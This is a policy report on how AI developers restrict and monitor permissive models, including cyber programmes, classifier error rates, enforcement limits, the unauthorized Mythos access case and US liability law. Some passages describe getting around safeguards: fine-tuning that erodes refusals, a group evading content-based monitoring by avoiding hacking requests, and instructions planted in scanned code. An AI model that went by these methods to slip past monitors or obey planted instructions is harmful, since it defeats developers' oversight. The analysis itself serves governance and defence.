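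Anthropic then moved towards a similar design. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until this was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, although it had called retention essential a few weeks earlier.

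Sending warnings to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen a bank's password or a bank employee is misusing the system, because the bank wants to know and has people to investigate. It works less well when the customer is a small firm running a consumer product. Unlike the developer, the firm can identify the user, but it may have nobody to review the warnings and may be reluctant to lose paying users. If Anthropic's staff never see the conversations, they can't easily tell whether a firm investigates the warnings or ignores them.

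### Filters that the customer can loosen

Customers cannot adjust the classifiers for weapons and hacking unless they are admitted to a programme for permissive variants. They have more control over the ordinary filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which are the most relevant to the public.

As of 2025, Microsoft ran such filters by default on the OpenAI models it hosted. Any customer could change how severe content had to be before a filter blocked it, but needed Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off. Google let Gemini API customers set the thresholds themselves, except for fixed protections such as those against content that endangers children. Amazon's version, Guardrails, ran only if customers set it up.

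Some customers have good reasons to loosen these filters. A crisis line would fail the people it exists to help if its software cut them off when they mentioned suicide, and a firm that moderates hate speech has to run hate speech through its model. Loosening the filters becomes a problem if fine-tuning has also weakened the model's refusals. OpenAI put Latitude in a comparable position in 2020, when it exempted AI Dungeon from filters that most other customers had to use. End users have no say in the change and no obvious way to learn of it.

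### The invented example with a classifier

In the invented example, 100 of the health company's 100,000 daily conversations contain a harmful request, and the tuned model answers 20 of them. The developer might add a classifier, trained for this subject, that catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. It would stop 19 of the 20 answers, leaving one a day. The model also gave one a day before fine-tuning, when it refused 99% of such requests without a classifier.

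The other 99,900 conversations are harmless, and the classifier flags about 500 of them. Of 519 flags in all, 19 are real, or under 4%. The proportion is so low because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them swamps the real cases. A lower false-alarm rate helps a great deal:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged per day | Share of flags that are real |
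|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (assumed) | 500 | 3.7% |
| 0.38% (Anthropic's 2025 system) | 380 | 4.8% |
| 0.05% (its 2026 successor) | 50 | 28% |

The company should not expect the rates in the bottom row. Anthropic measured them on general traffic, most of which has nothing to do with dangerous substances, while the health company's users routinely ask about drugs. Fable 5's trouble with harmless science questions suggests that false alarms rise quickly when questions are close to the subject a classifier screens for.

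Reviewing each of the 519 flags for three minutes would take about 26 hours a day, which a staff of four could manage. Reviewing every piece of individual medical advice would take more than 60 pharmacists. Without reviewers, the system has to act on flags automatically, so it makes sense to punish only people who are flagged repeatedly. Suppose each patient has ten conversations a month and false alarms occur at random. The chance of two or more in a month is about 0.1%, so among 300,000 patients around 330 would be wrongly punished. In practice there would be more, because somebody who takes a dangerous heart drug will ask about it repeatedly. And if the company identifies people only by visit, the husband never gets a second flag.

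The 95% catch rate is also generous. The classifier matters only for the 20 requests that the model has already failed to refuse, and these may be the ones that sound most innocent. If so, the classifier will probably miss a larger share of them than of harmful requests in general. If it caught 75% of those 20, five people a day would get an answer.

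## Can permissive models be kept away from a customer's own users?

Classifiers that block hacking requests also hinder cyber defenders, who have to find a flaw, and often prove it can be exploited, before fixing it. By August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now let approved security firms use models with fewer safeguards, but limit what those firms may pass on to their own clients.

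### Models trained to refuse less

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April 2026. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often. It can also analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The company warned that it might limit access where it couldn't see how customers used the model, for example under zero data retention or through another company's platform.

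OpenAI has since released several successors. In the table, an exploit is a working way to break in through a flaw, and Daybreak Red is the upper tier of OpenAI's security programme.

| Model | Release in 2026 | What OpenAI trained it for | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Fewer refusals, analysis of compiled software | Vetted vendors, organisations and researchers |
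| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | 7 May | Mainly fewer refusals | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | 22 June | Fewer refusals and more skill | Trusted defenders, in a limited release |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | Fewer refusals, finding unknown flaws, building exploits | Organisations in Daybreak Red |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Finding and proving flaws within a set scope | Selected Daybreak Red organisations |

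The early permissive versions were not much more skilled than the ordinary models. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI said it did not expect the May preview to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general-purpose model. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical on the company's own risk scale, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. An outsider who reached one of these models through a customer's product would have gained far more skill in November than in May.

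OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) has the best measurement of the fine-tuning's effect. OpenAI gave its models advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack, and counted how many they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and 2.0% in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, where OpenAI removes the classifiers that screen security requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

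Removing the outer filters therefore made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still refused them, but training removed the refusals. OpenAI wrote the test, and a completed request is not necessarily a successful attack. The figures also cover only hacking, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6-Cyber answers more readily on other dangerous subjects, such as poisons.

An example in OpenAI's May announcement shows why it matters who is asking. When asked to try an exploit on a named live website, GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards offered a way to check systems that the requester owned, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attempt the break-in. The request didn't indicate who owned the site, so the only reason to help was that OpenAI had vetted the requester. That reason doesn't apply when an anonymous visitor to a customer's product sends the same request.

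OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. This should help keep the model from straying from an authorised target to a neighbouring machine, but it does not stop an attacker who sets the scope to include a victim's machine.

### What OpenAI lets a customer pass on

OpenAI calls its programme for security customers Daybreak. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general-purpose models. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and adds the fine-tuned cyber models, though GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

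OpenAI approves customers for internal use of Daybreak only. They may not resell access to Daybreak, relay other people's requests to it, embed it in a product or open it to external users. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* defines internal use as work by the customer's own authorised team, and excludes "externally offered security services" and any product feature that passes outsiders' requests through Daybreak. A company's public chatbot should therefore not use a Daybreak model, even if the company has approval.

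These rules are awkward for penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems. OpenAI lists penetration testing among the uses of Daybreak Red and allows work on systems that the customer has explicit authority to test. But a firm that sells such tests is offering an external security service, so a bank's own testers could use Daybreak Red to attack the bank's network, while a specialist firm hired by the bank would need to join a separate partner programme.

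OpenAI launched that programme in June 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that partners could at first use GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards in the products and services they sold. From August they could apply for Blue or Red, depending on the work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare among the partners, and makes clear that a partner's access to the model does not pass to its client.

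OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* lets partners serve clients in two ways. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the client receives the result. In a product integration, the partner builds approved functions into "bounded product workflows and curated outputs". OpenAI does not publicly define "bounded" exactly. It admits partners case by case after they submit an interest form.

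Darktrace, a British security company, says its integrations will restrict both inputs and outputs and that its clients will not be able to use the model as a general assistant, according to Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program*. One early aim is to explain what a security alert could mean for a client's revenue and operations. A client's analyst might then read a paragraph about an alert without being able to type a question.

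### Anthropic's classes of external use

Unlike OpenAI's cyber models, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program adjusts the safeguards on existing Claude models, including the classifiers that block security work, and does not involve fine-tuning. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the program's current form, with three levels of access, on 6 October 2026. The model may still refuse requests from approved customers.

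Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Every level prohibits some conduct, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

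Approval under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* normally covers only work on the customer's own systems, as at OpenAI. A security firm that wants to serve clients must apply again for each service or product. Anthropic sorts these offerings by how directly the client's staff, who are the end users, can use the model.

| Class | What the end user can prompt | What the end user can see | Late October 2026 | Early December 2026 |
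|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Nothing, because the firm's staff operate the model | Finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open | Open |
| Constrained product | Nothing directly, though she may start or configure a task | Processed results, but no raw output | Closed | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Possibly her own instructions | Possibly the model's answers as written | Closed | Closed |

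The last class covers every other product for clients, including any that lets the end user instruct the model or read its raw answers. In October, Anthropic accepted only expressions of interest for both kinds of product. By early December it was reviewing constrained products and aimed to decide in about a week. Serving clients without approval breaches the programme's terms, and Anthropic may remove the firm.

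The security vendor Elisity illustrates the default position. Anthropic has approved it to use Claude on its own code and systems, and Elisity points out that this is neither a review nor an endorsement of its product. The product runs on private language models, so clients cannot send Claude requests through it, though they may benefit from better-tested software.

To see what the constrained class leaves open, suppose a vendor sells a code scanner built on Claude. The end user uploads a program and presses a button. The vendor's software sends the program to Claude with a fixed instruction and turns the answer into a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The user never writes a prompt or sees Claude's original answer.

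However, she supplies the code that the model reads. A dishonest user could put instructions for the model in that code. She could also upload somebody else's program and learn its weaknesses from the list. Limiting the output to a list of repairs makes both tricks less useful, since such a list helps an attacker less than a finished exploit would. The vendor could do more by scanning only code that the client can prove it controls. In a managed service, an employee who knows the client might notice that the code belongs to someone else.

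The two companies' rules compare as follows.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| What changes for the customer | Fewer refusals on general models, and fine-tuned cyber models in the Red tier | Looser safeguards on existing Claude models |
| Default permission | Internal use only | Internal use only |
| Managed services | Through the partner programme | Open, with separate approval for each service |
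| Products with limited inputs and outputs | Through the partner programme | Open for Defense Access only |
| Products that let end users instruct the model freely | Not among the partner routes | Not yet available |
| Access for individuals | Blue tier, for their own work | Defense Access, for their own work |
| Limit on users | Customer assigns access by role and project | 75 people for Red Team Access, 25 for Specialized Access |
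| Records | Zero data retention needs separate approval | Retention required, with some exemptions for internal use |

A vendor can predict more from Anthropic's rules, because the classes depend on two things the vendor can check in its own design. OpenAI's partners may get more powerful access, since the programme includes the Red tier. Neither company's public rules let an ordinary end user instruct a permissive model directly.

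### Who may use a life-science model inside an approved institution

In biology, the person who might misuse a permissive model may already work for the customer. A research institute has laboratories, materials and trained staff, so keeping outsiders away from the model addresses only part of the risk. OpenAI runs three relevant programmes, which differ in how far their rules apply inside the institution.

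GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI describes as its most capable model for life-science research, has the tightest rules. It is a research preview for eligible institutions. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an institution should admit only individuals with a defined, approved need, give them only the access their work requires, and withdraw it promptly when the need ends. The institution must also name a person accountable for safety and have controls against misuse by its own staff. OpenAI's application page does not say whether fine-tuning made the model refuse less.

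If an institute employs 2,000 people and 40 of them need the model for a project, limiting access to those 40 removes 98% of the accounts through which an insider or a thief could reach it. Those 40 include the people most able to misuse the answers, so OpenAI also asks for a way to report misconduct.

A second programme gives institutions trusted access to OpenAI's general-purpose models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits institutions to the activities in their approved application. An institution must confirm that it has periodic access reviews, channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. It also agrees to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims if someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms.

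Unlike the GPT-Rosalind conditions, these terms don't require a separate approved need for each user. The permitted activities include supervised scientific education, so an approved university could presumably admit students to a course that uses the models. The university attests to its controls on a form. OpenAI can ask for more documents before or after approval, but otherwise relies on the university's account of itself.

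The third programme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, serves selected institutions that already have service agreements. It allows more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, and still blocks help with weapons. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security before granting access, but its public description of the programme includes no rule about which employees may use the models.

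These programmes don't need a resale ban as explicit as Daybreak's, because each limits use to an approved institution or purpose. A drug company that offered GPT-Rosalind through a public website would struggle to show that every visitor had an approved need. At Anthropic, approval in one field does not carry over to another, and its cybersecurity programme leaves biology safeguards unchanged at every level.

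### What enforces the bans

At OpenAI, an owner of the customer's account must turn on Daybreak for a particular project, and cannot turn it on for the default project. Each API key, the secret code that a customer's software sends with every request, belongs to one project. A company can therefore run its public chatbot from one project and its security work from another, so that the chatbot keeps the standard safeguards.

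This protects well against accidents, and OpenAI has recently fixed a weakness in it. On earlier models, a request from an enabled project received the loosest safeguards available to that project unless the software specified otherwise. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, such a request gets standard safeguards unless the software explicitly selects Daybreak. An engineer who copies the wrong key into a public app is now less likely to expose a permissive model.

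Separate projects offer much less protection against a customer that intends to break the rule. If it connects the security project to its public website, OpenAI still receives requests from an approved project. GPT-6 Cyber normally accepts API requests only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance. This hinders a thief who has copied a key to another computer, but it doesn't identify the website's visitors, because their requests would all arrive from the customer's own server.

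Anthropic also requires a separate workspace and limits the number of people with access. Red Team Access allows up to 75 people and Specialized Access up to 25, including all administrators. Everyone must belong to the team named in the application. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until the number is back within the limit. These limits make it hard to hand out accounts to clients, but they don't cover people whose questions are passed on by an employee or a program.

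Customers on Anthropic's Team plan cannot separate their work in this way, because approval applies to everyone in the organisation. Anthropic tells them not to serve clients through that organisation until it has approved the service. A small security firm may have to buy a second account to follow this rule.

The login rules deal mainly with theft. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key, and organisations in the Red tier to enforce single sign-on, which makes employees log in through the company's own system. Anthropic requires Red Team and Specialized customers to use phishing-resistant logins, control the devices their testers work on, run background checks and turn off API keys in their approved workspaces. These rules make it more likely that the person who logs in is the employee Anthropic approved, but they don't cover what that employee then does for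 outsiders.

The remaining safeguard is the record of what people asked. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff review automated warnings. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support that review, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers it has exempted from data retention. Anthropic does not exempt constrained products, which makes sense because it does not know their end users.

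Records could reveal a breach if requests plainly came from members of the public. Traffic volume would be a poor clue. If 25 approved testers each run ten automated agents, and each agent sends a request every 30 seconds, they send 240,000 requests in an eight-hour day, as many as a public chatbot that handles 80,000 three-message conversations. A security firm's legitimate work also involves many unrelated companies, so a reviewer might need the firm's contracts to tell a proper managed service from a disguised product.

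The written ban is still useful because it removes any doubt about whether a customer had permission. A developer that finds outsiders using a permissive model can cut off the customer without arguing about the quality of the customer's safeguards. The ban also steers honest vendors towards designs that a developer has reviewed. Dishonest vendors are more likely to be caught through a complaint or investigation than by a technical control.

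### Unapproved users of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest known failure of restricted access involved Claude Mythos Preview, not a customer's product. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and, because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws, limited it to Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used it to secure important software. None of the reports on the failure describes Mythos as a version fine-tuned to refuse less.

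Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a claim by Bloomberg's source that the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

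Anthropic then revoked the access and reported no other such problems, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin for public bodies dated 28 April 2026. The bulletin puts the number of people at three and treats vendors' portals as part of the risk of sharing such models with partners.

There is no public evidence that the group harmed anyone, and a single case can't establish how often restricted access fails. But it shows a weakness in relying on the content of requests to detect unauthorized users. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so as not to attract attention, and a classifier that looks for dangerous questions isn't designed to flag ordinary ones from people who shouldn't have access. Detecting those people requires checks on accounts, devices and places of work.

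Vetting the members of Glasswing would not have prevented it either, since the outsiders came in through a vendor. Each partner in a programme adds more points of entry through its own employees, contractors and systems. Anthropic's October rules on background checks, devices and named teams address this weakness among its customers, but do not apply to the firms that work for Anthropic itself.

### What the restrictions cost small organisations

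The invented health company needed vetting as a customer when it dealt with a model developer, but it becomes a user of another company's product when it buys security software to protect its patients' records. It probably has no penetration testers, so it wouldn't qualify for Red Team Access or know how to use it.

For such organisations, the price depends largely on which class of service a vendor may offer. Suppose a security firm checks 2,000 small clinics and schools once a month, and a specialist spends two hours reviewing each report before sending it out. That takes 4,000 hours a month, or about 25 full-time specialists. At $100 an hour, each client pays $2,400 a year for review alone. A constrained product could send out most reports automatically. Anthropic's decision to accept such products probably matters more to a rural clinic than any new tier for experts.

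Defense Access lets a constrained product find flaws and check whether they are real, but not carry out a full penetration test. A clinic that wants to know whether an intruder could reach its records still needs people to test this. The requirements for Red Team Access also favour established firms. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have existed for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. These conditions are reasonable evidence of competence, but a capable tester working alone may not meet them.

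Some security companies object to such restrictions because criminals don't face them. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a vendor that Anthropic has verified, told SecurityBrief, "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". He has a commercial interest in wider access, but his point is fair for abilities that criminals can already get elsewhere. It is weaker for a model such as GPT-6 Cyber. If any subscriber to a security product could instruct that model freely, a criminal could use it by subscribing.

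Small organisations also don't need unrestricted access to the model. A clinic needs to know which of its systems is vulnerable and to get a fix that works, but it has little use for a working exploit. A managed service or a constrained product can deliver the fix without letting the clinic's staff instruct the model. The bans therefore hurt small organisations mainly through delay and higher prices, provided that their vendors can get approval.

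Developers have tried to reduce that drawback by sharing the findings instead of the model. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic changed its earlier position and let organisations that used Mythos warn others exposed to similar flaws. This helps a clinic that has never dealt with Anthropic, as long as somebody with access finds the flaw and passes the warning on.

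The people who maintain open-source software also often lack resources. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. OpenAI pays security researchers to help such projects, and more than 30 had joined the scheme by June. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. It also launched a programme to supply models and engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport.

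Under these schemes, a small organisation still depends on decisions made by governments and model developers. On 12 June 2026 the White House directed that no foreign national should use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by pausing both models for all users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security industry. A vendor that had built its product on one of these models lost access to the model without breaking any rule, and its clients had no say.

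The California centre advises public bodies to examine how much they depend on managed services and online software, and to strengthen organisations with few resources. A clinic could ask its security vendor which functions would stop if a model became unavailable. The vendor could keep a second developer's model ready, but to use permissive models from both developers, it would need approval from each.

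## Who pays under US law when a customer's user is harmed?

An injured end user can't enforce a developer's terms, including its bans on passing on permissive models. If the adult dose injures the feverish child in the invented example, the family would have to seek compensation through tort law, the mostly state law that requires people to pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. Tort law doesn't depend on a contract, so the father can sue the health company, the model developer or both. How much each would have to pay is unsettled, and the closest American ruling concerns a different kind of product.

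### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional and celebrity characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. On 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including claims against Google. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling indicates which arguments are open to an injured user, but not who would have won.

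Character Technologies trained its own model for the companion app rather than tuning another company's as a vetted customer, and Google's role was closer to that of a cloud host. But Garcia alleged that Google did more than host the app. The founders had developed an earlier language model, LaMDA, at Google, and she said the model behind the app was first built there too. From May 2023 Google supplied the processors that ran it. In August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to the model and brought the founders back. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025).

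No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Early in 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. Google also settled. The amount is undisclosed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*), so outsiders can't tell what the claims against Google were worth.

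### The claims an injured person could bring

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In Florida, a company owes a duty of care when it creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control that risk. The Florida court found that Garcia had alleged both. The health company clearly meets this test. The developer may too, because it trains the base model, tests the tuned copy, and can scan the live traffic and suspend the customer.

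As well as a duty, the father must prove that carelessness caused the injury. Stricter refusal testing by the developer would not have caught the wrong dose, so his negligence claim is much stronger against the company that knew its users would ask about doses and didn't check the answers.

Product liability can be easier to prove, because the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if it was careful. But courts generally don't treat ideas or information as products. Judge Conway allowed product claims that arose from the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not claims that arose from the ideas the characters expressed. A wrong number in an answer looks like information, so the father's lawyer would focus the complaint on the service giving a dose without first asking the patient's age. That looks like a faulty design, and the health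 company chose it when it built the website.

The father could also argue that nobody warned him adequately, but the company's disclaimer may defeat that claim even if he never saw it. As the ruling describes Florida law, a person who didn't read the warning can't show that a failure to warn caused the injury.

Consumer protection law covers deception. In Florida, the plaintiff must show a deceptive or unfair practice, a causal link and actual damages. Some Character.AI characters insisted that they were real people, and Garcia alleged that her son believed them, which was enough. The judge noted that Garcia had not alleged that her son believed a character described as a licensed therapist was actually licensed. A health service that called its chatbot "Nurse Amy" would face this claim from a father only if he thought he was talking to a nurse.

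The family of the poisoned wife doesn't need a contract to sue either, since Florida extends strict product liability to bystanders whose injury was foreseeable. Their main difficulty is the husband's crime. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as the real cause and excuse whoever made it easier, unless the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. That exception would matter here because OpenAI tests whether tuned models give instructions for illicit acts, so it could hardly argue that nobody would ask for them.

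Either company might also argue that the US Constitution protects the model's answers as speech. Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that a language model's output is speech. The case settled without resolving the question.

### When the maker of a part answers for the whole product

A bolt manufacturer doesn't normally pay when somebody else uses its bolts in a badly designed ladder. The component-part doctrine expresses this rule, with two exceptions. The Florida court took them from an influential summary of American law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*:

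- The part itself was defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The part's maker substantially participated in integrating it into the design of the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Judge Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged Google's liability as a component maker. Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. It would not have been enough for the app to use technology similar to what Google had published. The judge contrasted Garcia's allegations with an earlier case in which a seat maker had designed car seats with Saturn, the carmaker, and still hadn't participated enough to be liable.

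*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the ruling and suggests that uncertainty about a new technology led the judge to the wrong decision. The ruling's reliance on processors is its most doubtful step. Every company that rents computers from Amazon or Microsoft needs them to run its product. If supplying them counted as taking part in the product's design, cloud hosts would be liable for almost everything on the internet. A later court could easily limit the ruling to Google's alleged part in building the model.

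When a customer does its own fine-tuning, as the health company did, the developer has a good defence under the second exception. The company picked the transcripts, wrote the instructions and built the website. The developer ran the training on its own computers, but through an automated service that treats every customer alike. According to the Restatement's comments, providing technical services or advice about a part is not substantial participation by itself.

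The first exception is more dangerous for the developer. Before tuning, the model refused 99% of harmful requests, so it seems to have been sound when the company chose it. However, the developer sold it as a model to be tuned, and researchers have known since 2023 that harmless training files can weaken refusals. The husband's victims could argue that a part is defective if it loses a safety feature in the use for which its maker sold it. But the effect varies greatly between models, so the case would depend on how this model behaves after tuning, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

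The developer's position is weaker if its own staff tuned the model for the customer. The tuned model is then the part the developer made, so a dangerous loss of refusals would be a defect in that part. The Restatement's comments protect a supplier that merely builds a part to the buyer's specification from being treated as a designer of the whole product, but this protection doesn't cover defects in the part itself.

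A permissive variant such as GPT-5.6-Cyber complicates the point, because approved customers, such as professional testers, want it to refuse less. If a customer connected the model to its public website against the rules, the developer would argue that the model was a sound component that the customer had misused. The written bans on external use would be valuable evidence for that argument, particularly if the developer had also looked for breaches.

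### When a supplier may rely on an expert buyer

A supplier accused of failing to warn the people who eventually used its product can raise the sophisticated-intermediary defence. A firm that sells a chemical in bulk, for example, cannot directly warn every worker who later handles it. In *Webb v. Special Electric*, a 2016 asbestos case, California's Supreme Court required a supplier to show that it either adequately warned the buyer or sold to a buyer that already knew of the danger, and that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn users. Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to warn users, and how practical it would be for the supplier to warn them directly.

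A model developer resembles the chemical firm in some ways, because it doesn't control the customer's website and may not know who visits it. An established medical company also knows far more about wrong doses than the developer does, so the developer can reasonably rely on it to warn patients about them.

The same company may know nothing about how tuning changed the model's refusals, because a customer whose model passes OpenAI's or Microsoft's release test isn't told by how much it passed. Even a hospital with pharmacists on staff can't warn people that the refusal rate fell from 99% to 80% if nobody has told the hospital. A developer that gives customers the measured refusal rates for each subject would have a much better claim to this defence than one that gives them only a pass or fail result.

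Relying on the buyer is harder to justify when the developer did the tuning, because the developer then knows the model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. It is also hard to justify when anyone with a credit card can tune a model, since the developer hasn't checked whether the buyer is sophisticated. The defence mainly applies to claims about missing warnings, so it wouldn't defeat a claim that the model itself was defective.

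### Does vetting help the developer in court?

Vetting gives the developer evidence that it took care and had grounds to rely on the customer. The vetting records can also be used against the developer, as Garcia's other claim against Google illustrates.

Garcia alleged that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Florida law requires actual knowledge for this, so carelessly missing warning signs is not enough. The Florida court accepted that Google's research into the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. The law also requires substantial assistance, which excludes routine services. In 2023 the US Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against Twitter, whose services the terrorist group ISIS used the same way everybody else did. Judge Conway distinguished that case because Google offered its services only to highly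 sophisticated parties and adapted them to Character Technologies' needs.

A vetted customer's access to a permissive variant closely fits that description, so the approval process makes it easier for a plaintiff to argue that the developer's help was more than routine. The plaintiff must also show that the developer knew of wrongdoing, and the approval process doesn't establish that unless the developer learned something troubling.

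Suppose the health company said in its application that its product would handle 100,000 conversations a day with a disclaimer and an emergency number but no pharmacist. If a developer that requires professional review of individual medical advice, as Anthropic does, approved the application anyway, the father's lawyer would have written evidence that the developer had read about the missing safeguard. If the company had instead promised 60 pharmacists and never hired them, the application would help the developer's defense.

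Not vetting customers would help a developer defend against a claim of aiding and abetting, where ignorance is a defence even if it is careless. It would help little against a negligence claim, where the court asks what a careful developer would have foreseen. On balance, vetting should reduce the legal risk for a developer that acts on the answers and increase it for one that ignores them. A thorough check also costs far less than defending a death claim, so the legal risk is a poor reason to avoid vetting.

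### When the customer cannot pay

A harmed user who wins a judgment against the customer can collect only what the customer is able to pay. Character.AI reached a valuation of $1 billion within about a year of its public launch, and anyone vetting it in 2023 would have found a rich, well-connected company. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, citing high costs, potential litigation liabilities and its dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

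The bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, and an injured user normally has to seek a share of whatever is left after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company announced a sale of its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. The buyer can then run the app without taking on the old debts, and people with old claims must seek payment from the sale money.

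Users may not hear about the bankruptcy case in time. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company planned to inform current and past users through its blog and links in its app, because it did not regard them as creditors and thought emailing them all would cost too much. A family that had already sued would probably be listed as a known creditor. A teenager whose parents hadn't yet connected an injury with the app would depend on somebody noticing the blog post or the link.

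Claimants may still recover something from Character.ai's bankruptcy. The company had about $59.4 million in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, and more than $50 million in debts, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported a winning bid of over $32 million for the app and $20 million from Disney for a licence and certain other assets. The bid for the app includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

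The money may shrink quickly, however. In August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and at that rate $59.4 million would last about seven months. The total debt could also be far above $50 million, and the filings that Bot Mutiny read don't cover how the company will treat the lawsuits. It isn't public whether the families who settled were paid before October.

If, for example, $10 million remained to pay $50 million of ordinary claims, each creditor would receive 20 cents on the dollar, and a $2 million award would yield $400,000. Many firms that build on frontier models are much smaller than Character.AI and would leave less. Insurance may pay for some of the loss, but only if the customer's policy covers this kind of harm.

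Garcia's case concerned a model that Character Technologies had developed itself. By the time the company filed for bankruptcy, it had cut costs by fine-tuning open-weight models, which anyone can download. A user harmed by one of those models would face a bankrupt customer and a model maker that had never approved that customer.

### What California and Congress have done

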